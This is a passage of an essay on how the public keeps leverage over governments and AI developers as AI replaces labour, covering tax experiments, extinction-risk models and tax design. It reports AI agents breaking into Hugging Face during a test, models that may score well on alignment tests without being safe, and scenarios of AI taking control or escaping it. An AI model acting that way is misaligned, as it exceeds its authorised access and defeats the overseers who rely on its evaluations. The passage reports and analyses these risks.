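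Norway is the best-known case of a country that took in oil money without losing its democracy. Its oil fund held more than $300,000 per inhabitant by 2025. Drago and Laine attribute this to good government, and quote the economist Steinar Holden, who says Norway would be hard to copy because it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption, before anyone found oil. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. That is encouraging for today's rich democracies. But Norway still gets around 70% of its revenue from other sources, and most Norwegian adults have jobs, so it is a poor guide to a state that didn't need its people at all.

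### Experiments on taxes and accountability

Experiments can isolate the effect of taxes, which is hard to do by comparing countries because they differ in many other ways. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* studies an experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where the provincial government had never seriously tried to collect property tax from ordinary residents. In 2016 the government launched a collection campaign and randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods would get it. In the chosen neighbourhoods, collectors went door to door, registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the house and asked for payment on the spot. Elsewhere, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves, and almost nobody did.

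The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Weigel then counted how many people came to town hall meetings with officials or handed in a written evaluation of the government. Participation was about five percentage points, or 31%, higher in the taxed neighbourhoods, which implies a rise from roughly 16% to 21%. Travel and lost time cost the average participant about a day's household income. The effect was still present when measured, an average of eight months after the tax collection.

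People on the tax register were more likely to take part, but those who had paid were no more likely to do so than those who had not. Weigel thinks bargaining fits the evidence best, since people who had yet to pay could still withhold payment. Many comments at the meetings were offers to pay in future in return for better services. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?"

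In the United States and much of Europe, employers deduct most income tax before paying workers, so ordinary workers have little tax they could refuse to pay, and the Kananga result may not apply to them. It might apply better to AI companies. If a few of them paid most of a country's taxes, they could bargain with the government by threatening to move their business or data centres elsewhere.

In an experiment in Indonesia, Laura Paler used public awareness campaigns to study how people respond to taxes and to windfalls such as oil or aid money. People were more motivated to monitor and punish governments when they paid taxes, according to the summary of her findings in the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*

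It also matters whether people notice the tax. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports on 72 sessions of a game in Kampala, Uganda, with 16 volunteers in each. One player, the leader, divided a pot of 1,000 shillings between herself and a citizen, who could give up 100 shillings to fine her 400. The pot was a windfall in some sessions and came out of the citizen's earnings in others, through either a direct tax or a tax on something the citizen bought. The researchers recorded the smallest share each citizen would accept without punishing the leader.

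Citizens were most lenient about windfalls. When the game made the tax on goods obvious, they demanded about as much as under the direct tax, and 27 shillings more than when the same tax was hidden in the price. That is a small difference in a pot of 1,000, but data on 195 countries from 1980 to 2018 show a similar pattern. An increase in direct taxes of about 5% of GDP was associated with a 2.4% fall in corruption, while a similar increase in indirect taxes, such as value added tax, was associated with a 0.24% fall. The country figures are correlations, so they are weaker evidence than the game. Still, a government that replaced income tax with a consumption tax might raise the same money with less public scrutiny.

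In a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining companies, Alvarado et al. (2024) found it easier to make people feel that local taxes belonged to them than that the mining money did. Governments that relied on AI revenue would probably also have difficulty making citizens feel that the money was theirs, though an annual statement of each citizen's share might help.

### Pensioners and durable institutions

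The most obvious objection to this argument is that rich democracies already look after many people who do not work. About 100 million Americans over 15 neither have a job nor look for one. A retired 85-year-old pays little tax on wages, cannot strike and will never join the army, but still draws a pension. If governments looked after only people whose work they needed, pensioners should have been the first to lose support.

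Defenders of the disempowerment argument can reply that pensioners depend on workers, who have leverage and support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old. That is surely part of the explanation, but British benefit policy suggests that votes matter too. Britain raises the state pension each year by whichever is highest of earnings growth, price inflation and 2.5%, while most benefits for people of working age normally rise only with prices. Pensioners are much more likely to vote. They can also say that they paid in, which a generation that had never worked could not say.

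A second objection is that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Governments may have first extended the vote partly because they needed soldiers, but nobody proposes to take it away from people who are too old to fight. Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions change slowly, but think that incentives matter more in the long run. Their evidence comes mostly from ancient history. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to a small elite of warriors in chariots. Iron later made it possible to arm large parts of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. States that kept the old arrangements lost to states that adapted.

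This argument depends on competition between states. Drago and Laine fear that a country which taxed its AI industry to fund a basic income would fall behind those that did not. Yet rich democracies have spent heavily for decades on pensions, which do nothing to make a workforce more productive, without losing out to countries that spend less. A basic income would be less of a handicap in a much larger economy, provided it rose more slowly than GDP. A war or an arms race could change this, because governments then put everything they can into winning.

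### Pressure on AI developers in 2026

Elections and the courts are already putting pressure on AI developers, without any strike. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Voters elect California's attorney general, so the lawsuit relies on their power as well as that of the courts.

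States have also passed AI safety laws. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. It also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

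The penalties are modest. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Developers probably worry more about the publicity and legal risk of a reported incident than about the fine.

Data centres give local people another source of leverage, because they need land, water and a lot of electricity. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the land for a data centre complex called Project Blue, after residents objected to the water and power it would use. The developer continued with plans to build outside the city. Local refusals can delay a company and raise its costs, but they rarely stop it if another place will accept the project.

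Data centres also became an issue in the midterm elections of November 2026, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups in favour of AI safety did well. Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, partly because investors worried that the Democrats would slow data centre construction, according to Reuters in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

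These examples show that voters, courts and local councils can put pressure on AI developers today, but not what would happen if labour no longer mattered, because in 2026 most voters had jobs and paid taxes on their wages, and politicians still depended on the economy those voters ran.

### Which channels would survive

The answer depends on whether AI does most paid work or all of it. The table gives a judgement for each channel, assuming the country starts as a democracy.

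| Channel | What it depends on | If AI does most paid work | If AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | People with income of their own | Weak | Almost none |
| Strikes | Tasks that AI cannot do | Strong for a few workers, gone for the rest | None |
| Purchases | Money to spend | Depends on benefits and ownership | Depends on benefits and ownership |
| Service in armies and offices | Posts that people still fill | Survives in part | Survives only where the law reserves posts for people |
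| Votes | Honest counts and losers who leave office | Survives | Survives, with less behind it |
| Courts | Independent judges and officials who enforce rulings | Survives | Survives, with less behind it |
| Local permits | Local control over land, water and power | Survives, perhaps stronger | Survives unless national governments override it |

Strikes would lose power in some jobs more than in others. If a few essential tasks still needed people, the workers who did them, perhaps electricians who keep data centres running, could hold more power than any union has today. But they would be a small group, and they might not use that power on behalf of everyone else.

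As strikes lost force, communities could gain leverage from their power to refuse permits. If hardware were the bottleneck, as in the model by Growiec and colleagues, land and electricity would be among the most valuable things a community could refuse. But a national government that believed it was in a race with a rival would be tempted to take the decision away from local councils.

Votes and courts are the sources of leverage most likely to last, but they depend on people to carry out the results. A defeated president leaves office partly because soldiers and officials would not obey one who stayed. Keeping people in armies, police forces, courts and election offices may therefore protect the public's leverage more than keeping them in factories, even where AI would do the work better. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to push governments towards automating these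 jobs, which would make this hard to sustain. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the overall process.

The public's one clear advantage is that it can act early. *Position* urges governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens, and the same argument applies to rules on who owns AI companies or who receives the proceeds. A later government could repeal any of these measures, but it would have to take something away from people who already had it. Norway's experience suggests that arrangements made before the money arrives are the most likely to last.

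## When people who share in AI's profits still insist on safety

Votes and courts protect the public from dangerous AI only if people want to use them that way. Someone who gets a monthly payment from AI profits might hesitate to vote for rules that would shrink that payment. How hard people push for safety depends on how much more they expect to gain from AI, what they could lose, whether their income rises with the companies' profits, and how much they can find out about the danger.

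### How much risk growth can justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), built a simple model of the trade-off between faster growth and human extinction. An economics journal published a later version as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the model, society chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Consumption grows at rate g while the AI runs, so a person who started with c₀ ends up with

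c = c₀ × e^(gT)

Each year of running the AI also brings a probability δ of killing everyone, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). The survivors consume c every year from then on. Jones looks for the T that gives the highest value of

e^(−δT) × u(c)

where u(c) is utility, a number for how good a year of life is at consumption c, with death set at zero. One more year of AI is worth the danger as long as

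δ × v(c) < g, with v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar, and v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American, because researchers value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

As people get richer, v rises, because another dollar means less to them and they would lose a better life by dying. How fast it rises depends on relative risk aversion, γ. With γ = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility approaches an upper limit. The table gives Jones's results for an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction.

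| Risk aversion (γ) | Best number of years to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times as high | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice in all three rows is never to switch the AI on, because the growth rate divided by the risk is then 5, and a year of life is already worth 6. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, but they show that the best choice depends heavily on a number nobody knows.

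A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk, taken when society adopts the AI. If growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, the largest acceptable risk is 35% when γ is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1% at γ = 2 and 2.6% at γ = 3. Better health matters much more. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. This is because longer life directly offsets the danger of dying, while extra consumption adds less and less to well-being as people get richer.

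Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and concedes that many people would disagree. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than he calculates. His model also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. Tom Houlden's extension of the model adds a pause before deployment, and a 2025 correction to its code showed that pausing is sometimes the best choice.

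### One household's gamble

Jones's utility functions can be applied to a single household. Suppose it consumes the US average of $40,000 per person, and write V for the value of the rest of its members' lives. It can vote for an AI project that would raise its consumption for good but would kill everyone with a one-off probability δ. It should accept if

(1 − δ) × V(after) > V(before)

so the largest risk worth taking is 1 − V(before)/V(after). With consumption measured in multiples of today's average, log utility is 6 + ln c, and utility with a risk aversion of 2 is 7 − 1/c. Both equal 6 today, to match the value of a year of life. Doubled consumption raises the first to 6.69 and the second to 6.5. The household should then accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/6.69, or 10.4%, in the first case and 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7%, in the second.

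| What the project does to consumption | Largest risk worth taking, log utility | Largest risk worth taking, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Adds $12,000 a year (30%) | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Doubles it | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Raises it without limit | 100% | 14.3% |

A household that gets nothing from the project has no reason to accept any risk. If the test bill's $12,000 payment depended on the project, the same household could reasonably accept a risk of around 4%. Sharing the gains from AI can therefore weaken the public's demand for safety.

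The risk a household should accept also depends on how much it already consumes. A household that consumes half the average should accept a risk of 11.6% to double its consumption under log utility, and 16.7% with a risk aversion of 2. One that consumes twice the average should accept only 9.4% and 3.7%, respectively. Jones also expects the poor to be more willing to gamble than the rich. People become more careful when they receive money they will keep whatever happens to the next AI project, and less careful when the money arrives only if the project goes ahead. A government that wanted cautious voters would therefore pay them out of gains already made.

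The percentages are rough because researchers estimate the value of a year of life largely from small risks, such as the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, and nobody knows whether the estimates hold for a one-in-ten chance of death. The household in the model also gives no weight to its grandchildren. Still, the same functions imply that it should give up about 6% of its consumption, or roughly $2,300 per person a year, to remove a 1% risk of extinction. In a later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI could be justified even for people who care nothing about future generations.

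### Losing the income along with control

In Jones's model, a disaster kills everyone, rich or poor. But people could also lose control of AI systems and survive, and then the source of their income would matter a great deal.

Korinek and Lockwood model an economy in which a single AI entity owns all the capital and spends part of the output on its own goals. People consume only what the government can collect from it in tax. Growiec and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Companies might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems to keep up with competitors, or the systems might take control by force. If the systems still respected human property, the human and AI economies would both grow, but the human one would become an ever smaller fraction of the total. If they did not, they could set people's incomes at any level, "potentially at zero", and every scheme for sharing the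 gains would stop working.

If the household on average consumption got half its income from AI companies and lost that half, its utility would fall from 6 to 5.3 under log utility, or to 5 with a risk aversion of 2. By that measure, the loss would be 12% to 17% as bad as death. A household that lived entirely on such payments would have no money for food if they stopped, so an escaped AI that harmed nobody directly could be as bad for its members as one that killed them. A nurse whose wages came from patients would lose much less. People who live on AI's output therefore have a strong reason to want aligned systems, and this partly offsets the effect of sharing the gains.

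But that reason only helps if people see the danger coming. In the version with two economies, payments could continue and even grow while people gradually lost their say over most of the world's output. A voter who judged AI by whether the money arrived each month would notice nothing wrong until it stopped. The household would also see the gain from a risky project in its next few payments, while the loss of control might come decades later, if at all.

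### Fixed payments and shares

Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), a founding work on conflicts of interest inside companies, explains why the owners of an indebted company may take risks that its lenders would refuse. Lenders are owed a fixed sum however well the company does, while shareholders keep whatever is left after the debt is repaid and lose no more than their shares if the company fails. Suppose an AI developer owes its lenders $80 billion. If it tests a new model for another year, the company will certainly be worth $100 billion. If it releases the model now, the company has an even chance of being worth $180 billion or nothing.

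| Average value, $ billion | Test for another year | Release now |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 100 | 90 |
| The lenders' claim | 80 | 40 |
| The shareholders' claim | 20 | 50 |

An early release destroys $10 billion of value on average, but the shareholders gain $30 billion because the lenders lose $40 billion. If the company had no debt, its shareholders would bear the whole loss and choose the extra year of testing. So owning shares encourages gambling when someone else bears part of the loss. For an AI developer, those others include everyone its systems could hurt, since a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth.

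The same difference applies to the ways a government might pay its citizens. Suppose the household's $40,000 already includes $12,000 from AI companies, and a hurried release would double their profits. If the payment is fixed, the household gains nothing from the release and should accept no risk to its life for it. If the payment is a share of profits, it rises to $24,000, as in the second row of the earlier table, and the household has a reason to accept a risk of about 4%. A fixed payment that stops if the companies collapse makes citizens like lenders, who lose money if a gamble fails but don't share the gains if it succeeds.

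Growiec and colleagues point out that a basic income fixed in dollars would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, so they want to link it to output or to the capital stock. They expect capital owners to lobby against the link. Korinek and Lockwood like shares because they insure the public. If AI does little, people still have their wages, and if it takes most jobs, their shares become valuable. Linking people's income to growth protects them from being left behind, but it also gives them a financial interest in AI advancing quickly. One compromise would be to tie payments to GDP averaged over several years, so that they still grow with the economy but no single company's release changes them much.

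Lenders also protect themselves with covenants, loan conditions that forbid the borrower from taking certain risks. Safety law can protect a public that owns shares in the same way, if the government enforces it against companies it has invested in.

### States that profit from what they regulate

American states have been in that position with cigarettes. In 1998 they settled lawsuits against four tobacco companies for payments they estimated at $246 billion over 25 years, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government. The annual amounts depend partly on how many cigarettes the companies sell. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers into thinking light cigarettes were less harmful. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond guaranteeing that the winners would be paid if the appeal failed. Philip Morris said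 the bond could bankrupt it and put at risk a $2.5 billion payment it owed the states that April.

Attorneys general from 37 states and territories then asked the judge to lower Philip Morris's bond, the Associated Press reported in *Judge asked to lower tobacco bond in Illinois lawsuit*. Many of them had sued the tobacco industry a few years earlier. In their brief, published by the Washington State Attorney General, they asked for a bond that would avoid "any adverse effect on payments to the states" while still protecting Illinois consumers. The Illinois Supreme Court eventually let Philip Morris appeal after posting a $6 billion note and $800 million in deposits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Slashes $12-Billion Bond for Philip Morris*. The court threw out the verdict in 2005.

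Florida capped appeal bonds at $100 million in 2000, while a Miami jury was considering punitive damages against the tobacco industry, and more than 40 states eventually limited such bonds or required none. Settlement income was one motive, but business groups had also wanted caps for other reasons. The Illinois Senate, however, rejected a cap that would have cut Philip Morris's bond to just over $1 billion, according to California Healthline's *Illinois Senate Rejects Proposal To Cap Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond Payment*.

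The states' dependence on tobacco money did not make them friendly to smoking. In the year before the Illinois verdict, 21 of them raised tobacco taxes, and their total tobacco revenue then grew by 9% to $20.3 billion. They were willing to put financial pressure on the companies but not to let one go bankrupt. This qualifies the case for fixed claims, because a government that behaves like a lender will dislike both reckless gambles and any fine or court judgment large enough to threaten the borrower. A judgment of that size might be the only penalty that would deter an AI developer.

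Pollution records offer a broader comparison because American governments own many of the plants they regulate. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. The sample included more than 4,200 water utilities, 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). The enforcement figures come from an LSE blog's summary of the study.

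| Publicly owned facilities compared with private ones | Difference |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: chance of breaking clean air rules | 9% higher |
| Power plants and hospitals: chance of a high-priority violation | 20% higher |
| Water utilities: number of health violations | 14% higher |
| Water utilities: chance of a monitoring violation | 29% higher |
| Power plants and hospitals that broke the rules: chance of a fine | 20% lower |
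| Water utilities that broke the rules: chance of formal enforcement | 3% lower |

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A town that cleans up its power plant has to charge its own voters more, and a regulator that punishes another public agency comes into conflict with officials who can appeal to politicians. Fines also work less well on a body that pays them with taxpayers' money. The study compares existing plants, so some of the gap could come from other differences between public and private facilities, and the gap in formal enforcement against water utilities is small. The study is still evidence against the idea that public owners behave more responsibly because they answer to voters.

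Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and says that it would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. A safety rule that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the government $600 million on that stake, or about one hour of federal receipts. On a 50% stake, the size that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, the same rule would cost $15 billion, or about a day of receipts. Neither loss should stop a determined regulator. The temptation to reject the rule would be much greater if payments to households depended on the companies' value, because any politician who supported the rule would then be voting to cut those payments.

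The Cato Institute worries less about the budget than about officials, who may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of a company their government has backed. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder to protect themselves from regulation. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* proposes that any public stake come with a hard rule that the company gets no exemption from competition law, liability or safety regulation. The tobacco example suggests that such a rule is hardest to keep when enforcing the law might ruin the company.

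### What people want and what they can find out

Most Americans say they want safety to come first. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9% preferred speed. In a poll that year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it.

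These answers come from people who mostly lived on wages and received nothing from AI companies beyond whatever shares they held. They are in the first row of the household table, where caution costs them nothing. The questions also mentioned no financial cost of safety. Opinion could differ if slower development meant a smaller monthly payment, but no country yet pays an AI dividend that would let researchers test this.

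People also need to know roughly how large the risk is. The household on average consumption should accept the extra $12,000 if the risk is 3% and refuse it if the risk is 5%, but nobody can measure the danger that precisely. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is safe or has merely learned to do well on the tests.

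The non-profit evaluator METR has had closer access to the evidence than almost anyone outside the companies. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three of its researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that weakens with every new generation. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

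The review rested entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not, and it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its next review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But the public had less to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

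Outside reviews can still change what a company says. METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to publish a revised version. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training after a series of incidents in 2026. But readers of these reviews have to trust METR's judgement, and METR has to trust that Anthropic has shown it what matters. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should at least mean that companies no longer decide whether to allow outside reviews. A government that owned shares in the developers would have a reason to keep bad findings quiet, since publishing them would lower the value of its shares.

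## Replacing wage taxes with taxes on consumption, rents and capital

A government can take a share of AI's gains through taxes without owning any of the companies. What it should tax once wages have shrunk depends on who uses the economy's output, and Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages. In the post-labour stage, people earn little from work but still do nearly all the consuming, so the government can tax what they buy. In the later stage, AI systems produce most of the output and also use most of it, for example to build more data centres and robots, so a consumption tax would miss most of it. The same could happen even if AI stayed under human control, because a few owners who already had everything they wanted could reinvest nearly all their profits.

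### Taxing what people spend

Suppose the government adds 37.5% to every price and keeps the tax there for good. A worker who earns $1,000 can now buy goods worth $727 before tax, the same as under a 27.3% tax on wages. A retiree who had $100,000 in the bank on the day the tax began can buy goods worth $72,700, as if the government had taken 27.3% of the savings in one go. Korinek and Lockwood prove the general rule. A constant consumption tax at rate τ has the same effects as a tax of

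τ / (1 + τ)

on wages, plus a one-off tax at that same rate on the wealth people already own.

The one-off levy on existing savings raises money without discouraging saving, because nobody can go back and save less. But Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, points out that even a 100% tax on capital would distort nothing only if all saving lay in the past. People are still deciding how much to save, and they notice how governments treat those who saved before them. Every unexpected increase in a consumption tax repeats the levy on existing savings, even though the tax does not look like confiscation.

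Taxing the normal return does more harm because the loss compounds. At a return of 7%, $100 grows to $761 in thirty years. A 30% tax on the return cuts the growth rate to 4.9%, leaving $420. The tax takes 2% of what the saver could have spent after one year, but 45% after thirty. A consumption tax at a constant rate takes the same share whenever savers spend the money, so it gives them no reason to spend sooner.

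Korinek and Lockwood show that a government could replace any tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax and leave nobody worse off. Their proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that differences in earning power never change. Mass job loss would break the second assumption, and many people cannot borrow freely even now. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel. Removing a tax on savings would do little for these people, who would still pay the higher consumption tax.

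Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising 25% of GDP, roughly what all levels of US government collect now, would require a flat tax that takes about 31% of personal income or adds about 37.5% to the cost of consumption. Standard value added tax rates in the European Union run from 17% to 27%. Those countries also collect income taxes and social contributions, and no rich country has tried to fund its government with a consumption tax alone.

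High consumption tax rates encourage people to buy off the books or do more for themselves. In Korinek and Lockwood's example, a household washes dishes by hand because the tax makes a dishwasher more expensive, and people without jobs would have plenty of time for that. The damage grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so adding the test bill, which would raise the rate from 37.5% to 52.5%, would roughly double it. Korinek and Lockwood suggest offsetting part of the damage by taxing some goods more heavily than others, such as those used in time-consuming activities. Economists have mostly thought this not worth doing in rich countries, because the harm from discouraging work matters more, but that would change if few people worked.

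Consumption taxes also fall hardest on poor people, who spend nearly all their income. An equal payment to everyone can more than reverse this. With a 15% tax funding the test bill, an adult who spends $40,000 a year before tax would pay $6,000 and receive $12,000, while one who spends $200,000 would pay $30,000. But for someone with no other income, the payment would buy only about $10,400 worth of goods before tax. Keeping its purchasing power at $12,000 would require a tax rate of nearly 18%.

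### Taxing rents

A tax on rents avoids most of these problems if the government can identify the rents. One method is a cash-flow tax, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of an investment at once and then taxes everything the investment brings in. For example, if a company buys a $1 million machine under a 40% tax, the deduction saves it $400,000, so it puts in only $600,000 of its own money. If the machine earns the normal return of 7%, or $70,000 a year, the company keeps $42,000 after tax. That is still 7% of what it put in, so the machine is as worthwhile as it would be without the tax.

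If a monopoly raises the machine's income to $200,000, the government collects $80,000. Of that, $28,000 is a normal return on the $400,000 it gave up, and the other $52,000 is 40% of the $130,000 of rent.

This works only if the government pays companies when they lose money, which is hard to do without inviting fraud. Korinek and Lockwood also warn that high profits can be a reward for risk. The profit from one successful AI model may have to cover the cost of several that failed, and a tax that treated all of that profit as rent would discourage companies from trying again.

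Land is easier to tax because nobody can move it and the supply is nearly fixed. Korinek and Lockwood also list satellite orbits and rare earth deposits as possible sources of rent. But a tax cannot take more than the land earns, or nobody would want to own it. Trammell and Patel estimate that all natural resources together earn no more than about 5% of total income. They expect that share to stay low for a long time, though it could eventually become very large if solar panels and robot factories filled the available land.

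Monopoly profits from AI might be larger. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes that they settle at about an eighth of output, and also considers cases in which they reach a quarter or nearly half. Competition could keep them much smaller.

Revenue from taxing AI profits might also come too late to compensate displaced workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI...* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an AI monopoly whose product competes with some workers and needs others to build it. When companies first adopt AI, the monopoly's profit is tiny but displaced workers are already losing pay, so even a 100% profit tax cannot cover their losses. In the paper's simulation, profits are large enough only once AI is nearly six times as productive as it was at first adoption. Until then, the government would also have to tax the workers whose pay AI raises to make up the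 difference.

### Taxing AI capital directly

For the later stage, Korinek and Lockwood model an AI entity that owns all the capital, K. After the AI has spent what it wants on its own goals, each dollar of capital becomes R dollars over the year. The government takes a share τ of that total, and people live on the proceeds. What remains is next year's capital:

people's consumption = τ × R × K

next year's capital = (1 − τ) × R × K

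It is like harvesting a growing forest, where cutting more now leaves less to cut later. The best rate depends on β, the weight people give to consumption next year compared with this year. If β is 0.96, a year's delay makes consumption worth 4% less to them. With log utility, the best tax is

τ = 1 − β

or 4% a year. At that rate, one more percentage point of tax would raise consumption by a quarter straight away. It would also cut capital by about 1% a year relative to what it would have been. When β is 0.96, the future years that people care about lie 24 years ahead on average, and by then the lost growth also comes to about a quarter. The gain and the loss cancel, so there is nothing to gain from changing the rate.

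The productivity of the AI makes no difference to this result. Faster growth makes it more rewarding to wait, but it also makes people in the future so rich that extra money does less for them, and with log utility the two effects are equal. Korinek and Lockwood's more general formula is

τ = 1 − β^σ × R^(σ−1)

where σ measures how willing people are to accept low consumption now in return for high consumption later. Log utility means σ = 1. They consider a σ of about 0.5 more realistic, which is the same as the risk aversion of 2 in Jones's model of extinction risk. People then gain little from becoming very rich later, so they should take more now. With R at 1.2, a return of 20%, the best tax is about 11%. The table extends the calculation to other returns.

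| Yearly return on AI capital | Best tax on capital, σ = 1 | Share of the return it takes | Best tax on capital, σ = 0.5 | Share of the return it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 84% | 4.4% | 92% |
| 20% | 4% | 24% | 11% | 63% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% | 20% | 60% |
| 100% | 4% | 8% | 31% | 61% |

The tax looks low because it falls on the whole stock of capital as well as the year's return. At a return of 20%, the 11% tax gives people about 2.6 times as much to spend in the first year as the 4% tax does. But capital then grows by 7% a year instead of 15%, and after about 14 years people would be better off under the lower tax. The choice of rate therefore depends largely on how much weight to give people alive now compared with people alive later.

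Corporate income tax could be a starting point, since it already applies to legal entities that are not people. But its deductions for depreciation and interest now exempt much of the normal return, which the harvest is meant to tax, so governments would have to reverse that principle. The model also assumes that the AI pays the tax and spends the same share of its resources on its own goals whatever the rate. An AI outside human control might do neither, so the harvest depends on aligned systems more than any other tax does.

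### When hardware is the bottleneck

Growiec and colleagues favour capital taxes even if people own all the AI. In their model, once AI can do every essential task, almost all income goes to the owners of scarce hardware such as chips and robots. Owners pay a capital tax when they earn that income, but pay a consumption tax only when they spend it. They conclude that a capital tax reduces income inequality more than a consumption tax does, if the government shares out the proceeds of either tax equally.

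By their own formulas, a capital tax reduces inequality only slightly more than a consumption tax at moderate tax rates. Suppose all income comes from capital and everyone spends two thirds of it. A 10% capital tax and a 15% consumption tax then raise the same revenue. The capital tax reduces the standard deviation of incomes by 10%, and the consumption tax reduces it by 9%. If the government collected 35% of income, the reductions would be 35% with the capital tax and 26% with the consumption tax.

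The difference becomes large when rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people do, a pattern the formulas leave out. An owner who makes $10 million a year from capital and spends $1 million would pay $1 million under the 10% capital tax but only $150,000 under the 15% consumption tax. Trammell and Patel argue that a flat consumption tax would not stop ownership of capital from becoming ever more concentrated, even if the proceeds were shared equally. They recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, and especially on large inheritances, because people seem to save less for their heirs than for themselves. They concede that a capital tax would do more damage than it does today, since growth would depend on saving.

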